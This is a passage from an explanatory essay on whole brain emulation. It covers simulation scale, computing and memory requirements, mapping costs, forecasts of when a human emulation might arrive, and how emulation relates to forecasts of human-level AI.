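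Feng and colleagues later used 18,432 nodes of China's LineShine supercomputer to simulate 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses, again using point neurons and MRI-based connection probabilities. They don't report a slowdown figure relative to real time or a numerical comparison with a living brain. Their figures show spikes from 5,638 of the neurons in a "normal" version and an "epilepsy" version of the model. The two patterns look different, but comparing two models can't show that either resembles a human brain.

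| | Lu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Golosio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 86 billion | 20 billion (projected) |
| Synapses | 47.8 trillion | 100 trillion | 100 trillion (projected) |
| Neuron model | Point | Point | Point |
| Source of wiring | MRI and random choice | MRI and random choice | Random choice |
| Slowdown | 65 to 119 times | Not reported | Not run at this size |
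| Comparison with a brain | Functional MRI of one man | By eye, between two models | None |

Neither of the 86-billion-neuron models can learn, because their synapses never change strength. Feng and colleagues say they left out plasticity because there is too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. A faster computer would not solve that problem. Both models also lack the accurate connectome that a minimal brain emulation requires.

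### Models fitted to recorded activity

Other researchers start from recordings of brain activity and train a neural network to predict them. The best-known example for mammals is a 2025 "foundation model" of mouse visual cortex, a large network, trained on varied data, that researchers can adapt to new animals and tasks. Stanford University's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* explains that Andreas Tolias's laboratory recorded neurons while mice watched hours of action films, and the network learned to predict the neurons' responses. The team calls the version for a particular mouse that mouse's digital twin.

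The twin can also make predictions beyond its training data. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), one mouse's twin predicted the location and cell type of thousands of neurons, and connections between them. The researchers checked these predictions against electron microscope images of the same mouse's cortex from the MICrONS project. Activity alone can therefore reveal a good deal about structure, which is encouraging for efforts to combine the two.

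But the twin is still a simulation, and its artificial units don't correspond one-to-one with cells in the mouse. A mouse neuron responds to a moving edge because particular cells excite or inhibit it, while the twin predicts that response with layers of units that training arranged in whatever way reduced the error. A researcher who wanted to silence a certain group of inhibitory neurons and watch the effects spread might therefore find no equivalent units to switch off.

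More accurate prediction doesn't remove this difference, because a network could predict the responses to every film through a mechanism that no brain uses. Adding perturbation data, as Cowley and colleagues did for flies, would help. But the network would still need parts that correspond to the brain's parts to count as an emulation.

Stanford announced a human version in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train a foundation model on it. That is about 140 hours per person, compared with just over five minutes for the resting scan in Lu and colleagues' study. Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

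The Transmitter says the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility are still in question. For emulation, the main problem is resolution. The project will use a powerful type of functional MRI and magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. A cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average, and neither method can separate their individual spikes. More hours of scanning would improve predictions of the combined signal but would not show which neurons produced it. The model could still be useful in medicine or psychology, where researchers may not need that detail.

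### How much computing would a human emulation need?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the requirements for two kinds of model. The simpler one has point neurons. The more detailed one has neurons with five compartments, each with its own ion channels, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither model includes neuromodulation or lasting plasticity.

According to the data behind their estimates, running the five-compartment model of a human brain in real time takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps a second. Updating one synapse takes about eight operations per step, so 170 trillion synapses need 1.36 × 10^19 operations a second. The 86 billion neurons need 3 × 10^17, about 2 percent of the total.

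Synapses explain an apparent contradiction with *Building Brains on a Computer*, in which Schons gives one to ten million operations a second for a fairly simple neuron. Multiplying his figure by 86 billion neurons gives at most 8.6 × 10^17 operations a second, a sixteenth of the larger estimate. Simulating the five-compartment neuron itself takes about 3.5 million operations a second, which is within his range, but updating its 2,000 or so synapses at every step takes another 158 million.

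Most of those updates are unnecessary, because little happens at a synapse until a spike arrives. An event-driven program updates the synapse only then, using about 100 operations to calculate everything that has changed since the last spike. If neurons fire once a second on average, the synapses need only about 200,000 operations a second per neuron, and the two estimates agree.

The table's estimates for both models are based on the same reasoning. The point-neuron figures are rough and assume one operation per synapse at each step, or ten when a spike arrives, and 8 bytes of memory per synapse.

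| Human brain in real time | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second, updating every synapse at each step | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Operations a second, event-driven synapses | 2 to 5 × 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^17 |
| Memory | 1.4 petabytes | 2.7 petabytes |
| H100 GPUs needed to hold the model | 17,000 | 34,000 |

Zanichelli and colleagues compare the larger model with Colossus, a cluster that had 100,000 H100s, which are data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. Colossus had a theoretical peak of over 10^20 operations a second, but that figure applies to the dense matrix multiplication used in AI. On the scattered calculations of a brain model, an H100 can do at most about 67 trillion operations a second at standard precision, so 100,000 of them would provide roughly half of the 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second required. An event-driven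 program would fit easily within that limit.

### Why memory and connections run out first

With event-driven synapses, about 4,800 H100s could do the arithmetic for the five-compartment model, but holding the model in memory takes 34,000, so most of the processing power would go unused. Memory also limited how many neurons Lu and colleagues could put on each GPU. Their 14,012 GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, less than a tenth of what the five-compartment model needs.

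Moving the data is often harder than storing it. If the computer stores 16 bytes per synapse and updates every synapse at each step, it has to read about 27 exabytes a second. An H100 can read roughly 3 terabytes a second, so reading the data would take nine million GPUs, compared with about 209,000 for the arithmetic. Event-driven programs avoid most of this reading, but the synapses they need are scattered around memory, which makes each read less efficient.

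Signals also have to travel between chips. In the LineShine simulation, each process sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages of only 357 bytes. Network links work best with packets of several kilobytes, so sending these messages separately would use only about 4 percent of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundled messages going the same way. They also made use of the time spikes take to travel through the brain. If a spike isn't due for another 75 steps, the computer can deliver it while doing other work.

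These methods made the program 59 to 262 percent faster than a standard one. Even so, the simulation sustained only 24.4 quadrillion operations a second, about 1.1 percent of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. The network was no longer the main obstacle, but the processors still had to fetch scattered synapse data from memory.

The imbalance between processing speed and data movement has grown. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has improved about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the connections between chips. Over ten years, processing improves about 240-fold, memory bandwidth 10-fold and connections 5-fold. Forecasts based on processing speed alone will therefore make the hardware for emulation look closer than it is.

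Some large simulations save memory in a way that an emulation could not. Feng and colleagues' software can discard its synapses and recreate them from a random-number formula whenever a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the model, this cut memory use to 22 percent of the original. The method works because the wiring is random and never changes. A scanned brain's wiring has no such formula, and an emulation would have to store synapses changed by learning.

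### From 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs

A 2026 estimate that allows for lasting plasticity puts a real-time human emulation at 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class GPUs. It starts from the five-compartment model and doubles the memory for each synapse, for a total of about 5 petabytes. Storing numbers at lower precision reduces this to 3.5 petabytes, which gives the upper figure after loose rounding. Moderate deletion of the weakest synapses reduces the model to 2 petabytes and about 20,000 GPUs, and aggressive deletion reduces it to 1 petabyte and about 10,000 GPUs.

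Deleting synapses is the least convincing step. Nobody has shown that a biological model of a brain would still behave correctly without half or more of its synapses, and weak synapses might store some of what a person knows. The upper figure is therefore a better starting point, though the model could need more. If the numbers that control plasticity need full precision, it takes about 4.5 petabytes of memory, or 56,000 GPUs.

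The estimate also assumes that neurons fire about once a second. If they fired three times a second and each GPU reached 20 percent of its peak memory speed, reading the synapses of the unpruned model would take about 54,000 GPUs. Modeling more compartments per neuron, or the chemistry inside the cell, would raise the requirement further.

Extra GPUs can speed up an emulation only to a limit, because all of them have to finish one step before any can begin the next. The same estimate puts that limit at about five times human speed for 20,000 GPUs. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but updating the neurons alone would take about 11.

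All these figures are for running a finished model. Someone would first have to fit its parameters to data, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider the resources needed for fitting too variable to estimate reliably.

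## Can the milestones give a date?

Published dates for a human emulation range from 2019 to 2125. Forecasters extrapolated the price of computers, combined several uncertain quantities in a model, estimated what the work would cost, or asked experts. The few forecasts old enough to check show which parts of the problem people can predict.

### Hardware dates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough processing power to run a human emulation in real time. The date depended on the emulation's level of detail and on whether processing power per dollar kept growing at the past rate for supercomputers (tenfold every 3.7 years) or for ordinary computers (tenfold every 6.4 years).

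| Level of detail | Operations a second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

A budget of $1 billion brings these dates forward by 11 years on the faster trend and 19 on the slower one. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if electrophysiological detail is enough.

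The 2019 date has clearly failed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis, estimates that running 10,000 to 40,000 H100s costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or about $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, $1 million rents 57 of them for a year. Together they can do at most 3.8 × 10^15 operations a second at standard precision, about 1/260 of what a spiking network was supposed to need. Newer chips are better value, but not nearly 260 times better. GPUs are much faster at the matrix multiplication used in AI, but even at that speed, $1 million would buy only about 1/17 of the computing power needed.

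Part of the error was in the starting point. In the supercomputer column, $1 million buys 10^15 operations a second in 2008. The footnote for this figure cites Roadrunner, which reached that speed in May 2008 but cost about $100 million. Starting from Roadrunner's real price moves the 2019 date to about 2026, which is still too early.

The slower trend has been accurate so far. It reaches 10^18 in 2042, which implies about 3.2 × 10^15 in 2026, close to what the rented GPUs provide.

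Even a correct hardware forecast is little help in predicting when an emulation will arrive. A mouse brain needs about a thousandth of the computing power of a human one, so on the slower trend a spiking mouse brain would become affordable in 2023. That was about right, since Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest neurons would run on about 20 GPUs, which would cost $350,000 a year at $2 per GPU-hour. But nobody has emulated a mouse brain, because nobody has the data to do it. The data is missing for humans too, even though a project with the larger budget of $1 billion could rent 57,000 H100s for a year, nearly three times the 20,000 GPUs that Schons estimates for a human brain of the same kind.

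The best-known failed forecast is Henry Markram's 2009 prediction that a human brain could be simulated within ten years. By 2019, no one had emulated even a worm. According to Asterisk, the engineer Giovanni Idili announced on 1 January 2010 that his New Year's resolution was to simulate the whole brain of *C. elegans*. The worm has only 302 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain, but sixteen years later the worm models still reproduce only a few behaviours.

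### Combining the uncertainties

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include scanning and neuroscience as well as hardware. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts how often each result occurs. Each run of this one works as follows:

1. It picks a level of detail, usually close to electrophysiology, and calculates the processing power needed.
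2. It picks a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. It picks a future path for computing prices, based on past data, and finds when the budget buys enough power.
4. It picks a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning begins. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten. Learning to turn the scan into a working model gets a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
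5. The emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

Of the emulations that arrived in the model's 100,000 runs, half came before 2064 and 2.4 percent before 2040. In a fifth of the runs, computers never became good enough, because the model assumes that hardware progress eventually levels off.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed this last assumption in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on Overcoming Bias. He was responding to an earlier version, which used different hardware data and had a median of 2059. Hanson found it very hard to believe that the cost of artificial computing would soon permanently stop falling, especially while still far above that of biological brains. He also objected that a fixed budget limit amounts to assuming that economic growth will end.

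Hanson is probably right about the floor, but removing it doesn't necessarily bring emulation closer. Sandberg also ran the model with a plain exponential curve, which never levels off, and the median date moved to 2115. The exponential follows the slow long-run trend in computing and misses the faster progress after 2000. Two reasonable fits to past computer prices therefore give dates half a century apart, even without any disagreement about neuroscience.

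The neuroscience estimate has even less support. Sandberg assumes that the problem of interpreting scans can be solved, and he says his model largely combines his own guesses. The most useful part of the model is the fifth step, which doesn't depend on the numbers.

### Costs, surveys and forecasting platforms

Schons bases his forecast on costs and on conversations with experts. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the mouse emulation could easily take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because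 they will combine data from many individuals.

The report he led comes with an interactive calculator, the Budget Guesstimator. Users choose an animal and an imaging method, and the calculator breaks down the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that anyone can inspect each formula or propose a different value. This makes it easier to see where people disagree, but users still have to guess quantities nobody has measured.

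In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also gave estimates of three to eight years for the fish and fly and "a few decades" for a human. It was announcing the same report, which one of its investigators co-wrote, so its estimates aren't independent support.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024 for *What are memories made of?*. The median respondent gave even odds of a worm emulation by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Participants chose from a list of years that went from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so the human date is approximate. The response rate was 12 percent among specialists in memory and 7 percent among the other neuroscientists. People with strong views on emulation probably weren't much more likely to reply than others, since the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience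 of memory.

The forecasting site Metaculus combines its users' predictions. By October 2025, 173 forecasters had answered its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), and their combined estimate was November 2073. The site gave a range from January 2042 to 2207, which includes nearly every forecast in the table.

| Forecast for a human emulation | Made in | Early date | Central date | Late date |
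|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, hardware levels off | 2014 | 2053 (25%) | 2064 | 2080 (75%) |
| Sandberg, exponential hardware | 2014 | 2101 (25%) | 2115 | 2129 (75%) |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | 2075 (10%) | 2125 | 2200 (90%) |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 2042 | 2073 | 2207 |
| Schons | 2026 | None given | Late 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |

The dates differ partly because they are for different things. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that behaves indistinguishably from the brain it copies, while Schons expects a generic model without anyone's memories. His date for the generic model and the survey's date for the copy could both be right.

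Different definitions probably don't explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. Schons expects a fly or fish emulation between 2029 and 2034, but the median neuroscientist gave only a 10 percent chance of a worm emulation by 2035. Researchers might skip the worm, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggested. Forecasts also differ for mapping, the best-measured part of the work. Payne expects a complete mouse map by the end of 2029, while MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate of another 10 to 15 years.

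### Extrapolating the cost of a map

Mapping has the longest cost record, so it is the natural milestone to try forecasting. Suppose mapping a human brain cost $100 per neuron, as recent larval zebrafish work did. A brain with 86 billion neurons would then cost $8.6 trillion. Cutting that to $1 billion would require an 8,600-fold drop, to about one cent per neuron, or about 13 halvings (2^13 = 8,192).

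The date depends on how quickly the cost per neuron halves. Between the worm map of 1986 and the zebrafish work of 2025, that cost fell 165-fold, or 7.4 halvings in 39 years. At that average rate of one every 5.3 years, 13 more halvings would take about 70 years, and a human map would cost $1 billion around 2095. If the cost halved every one to two years instead, a human map would reach that price between 2038 and 2051.

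Zanichelli and colleagues show the cost per neuron falling towards about $1 by 2030, which means it halves every nine months. If that rate continued, the cost of mapping a human brain would fall to $1 billion around 2035. The same cost record can therefore support any date from 2035 to 2095.

The historical average can't be treated as a law because it compares two very different projects. Researchers traced the worm by hand, while software traced most of the zebrafish. The faster rates reflect recent improvements in software and microscopy, but nobody has shown that such a pace can last for 13 halvings.

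The starting cost is higher if it scales with brain volume instead of neuron count. A human brain has about 17 times as much tissue per neuron as a larval zebrafish's, so scaling the zebrafish price by volume gives about $150 trillion for a human map. The price would then have to halve four more times. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) scales up the Wellcome Trust's estimate for a mouse by volume and gets $20 to $59 trillion for a human map using electron microscopy, including proofreading.

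*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also calculates by volume, but counts only the cost of scanning. It estimates about $100 billion with electron microscopes and about $4 billion with expansion microscopy, provided someone can combine existing sample preparation for the latter with much faster microscopes. The table shows how long each estimate would take to fall to $1 billion.

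| Basis of the estimate | Cost now | Halvings to $1 billion | Years at the 1986–2025 rate | Years if cost halves every 1 to 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per neuron, from zebrafish | $8.6 trillion | 13 | 69 | 13 to 26 |
| By volume, from zebrafish | $150 trillion | 17 | 91 | 17 to 34 |
| By volume, from the mouse estimate | $20 to $59 trillion | 14 to 16 | 76 to 84 | 14 to 32 |
| By volume, electron microscope scanning only | $100 billion | 7 | 35 | 7 to 13 |
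| By volume, expansion microscope scanning only (hypothetical) | $4 billion | 2 | 11 | 2 to 4 |

The last two rows are much lower because they leave out proofreading, so they apply only if software makes proofreading almost free. Otherwise, a mammal's volume is a better basis for an estimate than a fish's neuron count. But the mouse estimate dates from 2023, and newer software may already have lowered it considerably.

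Schons's estimate depends on the same choice. He multiplies the cost of a mouse map by about 1,000 and gets around $100 billion for the first human map at current equipment prices. But a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, and multiplying his $100 million target for a mouse map by that ratio gives about $240 billion. Both figures exceed the tens of billions he expects the whole human emulation to cost, so his late-2040s date depends on prices falling further.

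The $1 billion threshold is also arbitrary. A government programme might spend $100 billion, which would remove more than six of the required cost halvings. If costs kept falling at the historical rate, the date for the $8.6 trillion map would then move from about 2095 to 2059.

### The slowest capability

Even a reliable date for a map of the human brain would not give a date for an emulation, which also needs functional parameters, update rules and a computer. If the computer is ready in 2030, the map in 2040 and the update rules in 2090, the earliest possible date for the emulation is 2090, not the average of the three dates, 2053.

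Because emulation needs every capability to be ready, a combined forecast is later than the forecasts for its parts. If three capabilities each have a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2050, and they are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 12.5 percent. For a 50 percent chance of emulation by 2050, each would need a 79 percent chance. With 20 independent capabilities, the number in the 2008 roadmap, even a 95 percent chance for each gives a 36 percent chance that all are ready.

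These calculations are too pessimistic because real capabilities aren't independent. Better scans help neuroscientists, and a large grant might speed up several fields at once. But a forecaster who has a good trend for one capability still can't assume that the others will keep up.

The forecast for recording living neurons depends heavily on which trend is used. A complete human recording would need 17.2 trillion samples a second, about 8.6 million times as many as the best mouse recordings collect now. That increase would take 58 years at the pace since 2008, but 99 years at the slower long-run rate that Zanichelli and colleagues also give, which is fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Physical limits may well stop either trend before then. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), which considered whether emulation could arrive by 2063, named tiny probes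 for collecting neural data as one of its two most uncertain factors.

Researchers hope to avoid complete recordings by inferring function from structure, but this method has never worked on a mammal brain, so there is no past rate of improvement to extrapolate. Sandberg points out that researchers also can't use similar projects to estimate how long such a problem will take, because they won't know which projects are similar until they have made a lot of progress.

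The rules of learning raise the same difficulty. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* proposes growing neurons in a dish, stimulating them and measuring how their molecules change. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs, so this step could be a minor expense or cost more than the scan.

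### Uneven steps and uncertain funding

It is hard to estimate a date for human brain emulation from the animal milestones because forecasts differ on the time between them. The survey puts 60 years between mouse and human emulation, while Schons puts roughly 10 to 20. Sandberg and Bostrom's trends would give 11 or 19 years if computing power were the only obstacle.

The gaps between animals also differ in kind. Researchers can identify a fly's neurons by type and switch them on or off, but most of a mouse's brain is too deep to record cell by cell. A human brain has 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and experiments on humans are strictly limited. Still, the step from mouse to human may need fewer new ideas if the methods developed for the mouse work on any mammal. So even if researchers emulated a fly in 2032, they could not use the time since the first worm model to calculate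 when a human emulation would follow.

Every trend depends partly on funding. Schons says his forecast of three to eight years for small brains depends on an investment of about $100 million, so it is partly a prediction about what donors and governments will do. If nobody funds the work, a missed date will be weak evidence about the science. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* says that spending on the scale of AI investment would bring emulation meaningfully closer but is unlikely.

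### Which steps could AI speed up?

AI has already reduced the work of tracing neurons, and it could help design experiments, fit models and write simulation software. Schons expects "extraordinary acceleration in some places", but doubts that the gains will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Technicians still have to fix, stain and image tissue, and chemical reactions take time. If AI instantly completed half the work in a 20-year programme, the other half would still take ten years.

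*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* imagines that superintelligent AI arrives tomorrow and sets to work on emulation. Proofreading becomes almost free, but several physical steps remain:

- Experiments to find the rules of neural change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of cultured neurons needs one to three months to mature.
- Testing the whole process on mice would take two to four months.
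- Scanning a human brain would take another two to four months.

These steps take between 7 and 20 months if done one after another. The analysis concludes that emulation would take at least about a year, and more plausibly several. Even a year looks optimistic, because by the same analysis, scanning a human brain in that time would take about 16,000 fast microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff. Finishing in two to four months would therefore take roughly 50,000 to 100,000 microscopes, and someone would have to build them first. The timetable also allows for only one or two rounds of mouse tests, although a single missing molecular label could force researchers to start again with a new brain.

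Forecasters have been sceptical that emulation would quickly follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly human-level AI. In a December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, 49 forecasters put the chance at 1.5 percent, with a range from 0.1 to 30 percent. This low figure could reflect doubts about whether anyone would bother, as well as whether it would be possible.

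### How much warning would there be?

How much warning people get depends partly on which capability arrives last. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that a series of animal emulations would give plenty of warning if hardware came last, but not if neuroscience did. Sandberg adds that a late breakthrough in neuroscience might follow decades of seemingly no progress in the field. If scanning comes last, few scanned brains may be available at first, and many emulations might be copies of the same few people.

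In Sandberg's main model, hardware arrives last in 56 percent of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With the older hardware data, neuroscience most often arrives last, at 51 percent. Developments since 2014 also suggest that neuroscience is more likely than hardware to come last. Computers can already run a mouse-sized network of point neurons, but the data and learning rules for a mouse emulation are missing. Hardware could still come last if an emulation needs detailed chemistry, but it probably won't if a coarser level is enough.

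If the breakthrough in neuroscience came late, computers would also be very cheap by then. Sandberg measures this "overshoot" by the number of human emulations that $1 million could run when the first one arrives. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the number is at most one. If neuroscience or scanning is last, it is often in the hundreds, and in the most extreme quarter of runs it is in the billions or more, though Sandberg doubts how seriously to take those cases. He compares them with a scenario that he and Carl Shulman described in 2010, in which software is the last obstacle and there is already plenty of hardware to run it.

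If Hanson is right that computing costs will keep falling, overshoot becomes more likely. The Metaculus forecasts seem to assume that they won't. In June 2026, the 41 people who had answered Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* expected one hour of an emulation's experience to cost about $5,300. Running a model with five-compartment neurons for an hour would cost an estimated $20,000 to $80,000 today. By 2073, when forecasters expect the first human emulation, even the slower 2008 trend would reduce the cost of running that model to less than a cent. Both Metaculus forecasts can be right only if hardware progress slows dramatically or an emulation needs over a million times more computing than that model. Different people answered the two questions, and only 41 answered the one about cost, so the forecasters may never have compared the two forecasts.

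The order also matters for safety. Peter Eckersley and Sandberg argued in 2014 that an earlier emulation would probably be safer, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Sandberg thinks society might need decades to adapt, so he recommends watching for early signs even if emulation seems unlikely.

A human scan should itself provide some warning, because thousands of microscopes and a large specialist workforce would be hard to miss. But this warning could come too early to be useful. If a government finished the map in 2050 and nobody could make it run, someone might discover the missing rules 30 years after the microscopes were gone.

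### What should change a forecast?

The most informative result would be a method that predicts how mammalian neurons behave from their structure and molecules alone. Researchers could already test such a method on the MICrONS sample. Success would greatly weaken the argument that emulation must wait for complete recordings of mammal brains, which may never be possible. If attempts kept failing, even with many more labelled proteins, the estimated date for human emulation should move decades later.

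A fly emulation that learned like a real fly would also be informative, because the optimists and the neuroscientists in the survey have such different expectations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each group is equally likely to be right, and the optimists' view gives a 60 percent chance of an emulated fly by 2034 while the neuroscientists' view gives 10 percent. If the fly arrives by then, confidence in the optimists should rise from 50 to 86 percent. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall to 31 percent, or by less if nobody funded a serious attempt. Few other results would separate the two views so clearly within ten years.

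The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes the worm as the first practical test, before larval zebrafish, mice and humans. A worm model that passed perturbation tests and learned new associations before 2035 would beat the survey's median forecast by ten years. That should change the forecast date for human emulation less than a similar success with a fly model would, because most worm neurons don't seem to spike.

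The most useful measure of progress in mapping is the full cost per cubic millimetre of mouse brain, including proofreading. The projects now working on 10 cubic millimetres will provide that figure. Comparing two or three such projects a few years apart would give a better estimate of how long the cost takes to halve than comparing the 1986 worm map with the 2025 fish map.

A larger simulation with random wiring should hardly change the forecast, and a faster GPU should matter just as little unless experiments show that emulation needs far more detail than point neurons. If each added level of detail kept improving models of a small circuit without ever making them good enough, the forecast date should move much later, and the estimated chance that emulation never works should go up.

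## What does the emulation path say about when human-level AI arrives?

A human emulation that could learn as people do would itself be human-level AI, so the date of emulation has some bearing on the date of human-level AI. Some people treat the first as the latest date for the second, and others watch emulation for early signs of human-level AI. Still others expect designs borrowed from partly understood brains to produce human-level AI before anyone emulates a person.

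### A latest date

A working species-generic human emulation would be a human-level AI, so the chance of human-level AI by any date is at least the chance of such an emulation by that date.

The emulation path is mainly useful for checking the forecasts of people who doubt other kinds of AI. For example, someone might give human-level AI a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2073, but accept the Metaculus estimate that a human emulation has a 50 percent chance by then. A human emulation would count as human-level AI, so these beliefs contradict each other and one of them has to change.

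The latest date depends on three conditions. First, the method has to succeed, which requires that scale separation exists and that researchers find the rules of learning. Sandberg's median of 2064 leaves out the fifth of runs that failed, so it implies only about a 40 percent chance of success by then. Second, funding has to continue for several decades. Third, the emulation has to learn, which a minimal brain emulation does not do.

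Even if all this holds, the date is probably too late to be of much use. Someone who already expects human-level AI in the 2030s learns nothing from a forecast that emulation would provide it by 2073. Some emulation forecasts may also assume that advanced AI will do much of the work, in which case they aren't independent evidence of when AI will arrive.

### AI forecasts beside emulation forecasts

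Metaculus' list of questions on AGI (July 2026) gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date |
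|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system that passes a set of language, mathematics and video game tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system that passes harder tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
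| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Schons | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s |
| Metaculus, emulation | A human brain emulated in full | 2073 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A digital brain that behaves indistinguishably from the one it copies | 2125 |

The institute's experts gave a median 80 percent chance that AI of this kind will exist before 2100, so their date of 2050 implies roughly a 40 percent chance by that year. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

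The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) estimates that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for the best model it tested in spring 2026. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the second half of 2028. This is only an extrapolation, and a model that completes half of METR's year-long tasks might still fail at much of what people do.

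The definitions differ too much to measure a lead by subtracting one date from another. Metaculus' weakly general AI could fall well short of human level, while the institute's definition is in some ways stricter than human level, because most people aren't better than 90 percent of professionals at anything. Still, the only real overlap is between the slowest AI forecasts and the most optimistic emulation forecast.

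The few forecasters behind the 1.5 percent Metaculus estimate for uploading within five years of AGI also seem to have given emulation almost no chance of arriving first, since an upload that came before AGI would presumably count too.

### Is progress in emulation an early sign of AI?

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, which many people regard as the start of the deep learning era. By 2026, the best AI systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person two working days. Nobody emulated a worm in those 14 years, so anyone who had decided in 2012 to start worrying about human-level AI only once a worm emulation worked would not have started by 2026.

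The major results in emulation don't seem to have come before jumps in AI either. Researchers published the first map of a whole adult fly brain in 2024, the year after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Most of the influence between the two fields has been from AI to emulation. Google's neuron-tracing programs are neural networks, and the model of the fly's visual system got its parameters from standard machine learning methods. Progress in AI is therefore a better early sign of progress in emulation than the reverse. Both fields also benefit from cheaper processors, which alone could make them advance together.

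This is only one stretch of history, and the pattern could change. If machine learning stalled because it lacked something that brains have, such as a way to keep learning from a few examples without forgetting older skills, a discovery about plasticity might restart it. In that case, a learning rule that improves artificial networks would be a much stronger sign of progress than another thousand cubic millimetres of mapped tissue.

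### Designs borrowed from brains

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) made a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom compared the processing power of computers with estimates of the brain's, and considered creating the software by methods modelled on biological brains. This needs much less than an emulation, because engineers could copy a principle the brain uses and ignore its other details.

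Bostrom took the idea further in *Superintelligence*, where he argued that work on emulation might produce neuromorphic AI first. Neuromorphic AI is based loosely on how brains work, and it could come first because partial knowledge of the brain would be enough to build it. He called this kind of link "technology coupling". Eth (2017) compares neuromorphic AI with emulation and AI built from the ground up, and reports Bostrom's view that neuromorphic AI is the least safe of the three.

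Carl Shulman similarly suggested that the knowledge needed for emulation might make powerful AI possible well before anyone emulated a person, a view he attributed to DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, among others. If so, he argued, faster scanning would mainly make AI arrive sooner and make its design more brain-like.

The most detailed version is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the essay, "partial brain emulation" means anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. Some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others, so researchers will understand the easiest parts years before the hardest. According to the essay, AI developers will use whatever is useful in the meantime. Another concern in the essay is that teams will use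 machine learning to fill gaps in their data, which is likely to make a model more capable faster than it makes it more human.

A team could try to avoid this by leaving out the slow changes that underlie learning. But the result might resemble a person for only about a minute, and the essay suggests it would be roughly as useful as today's language models.

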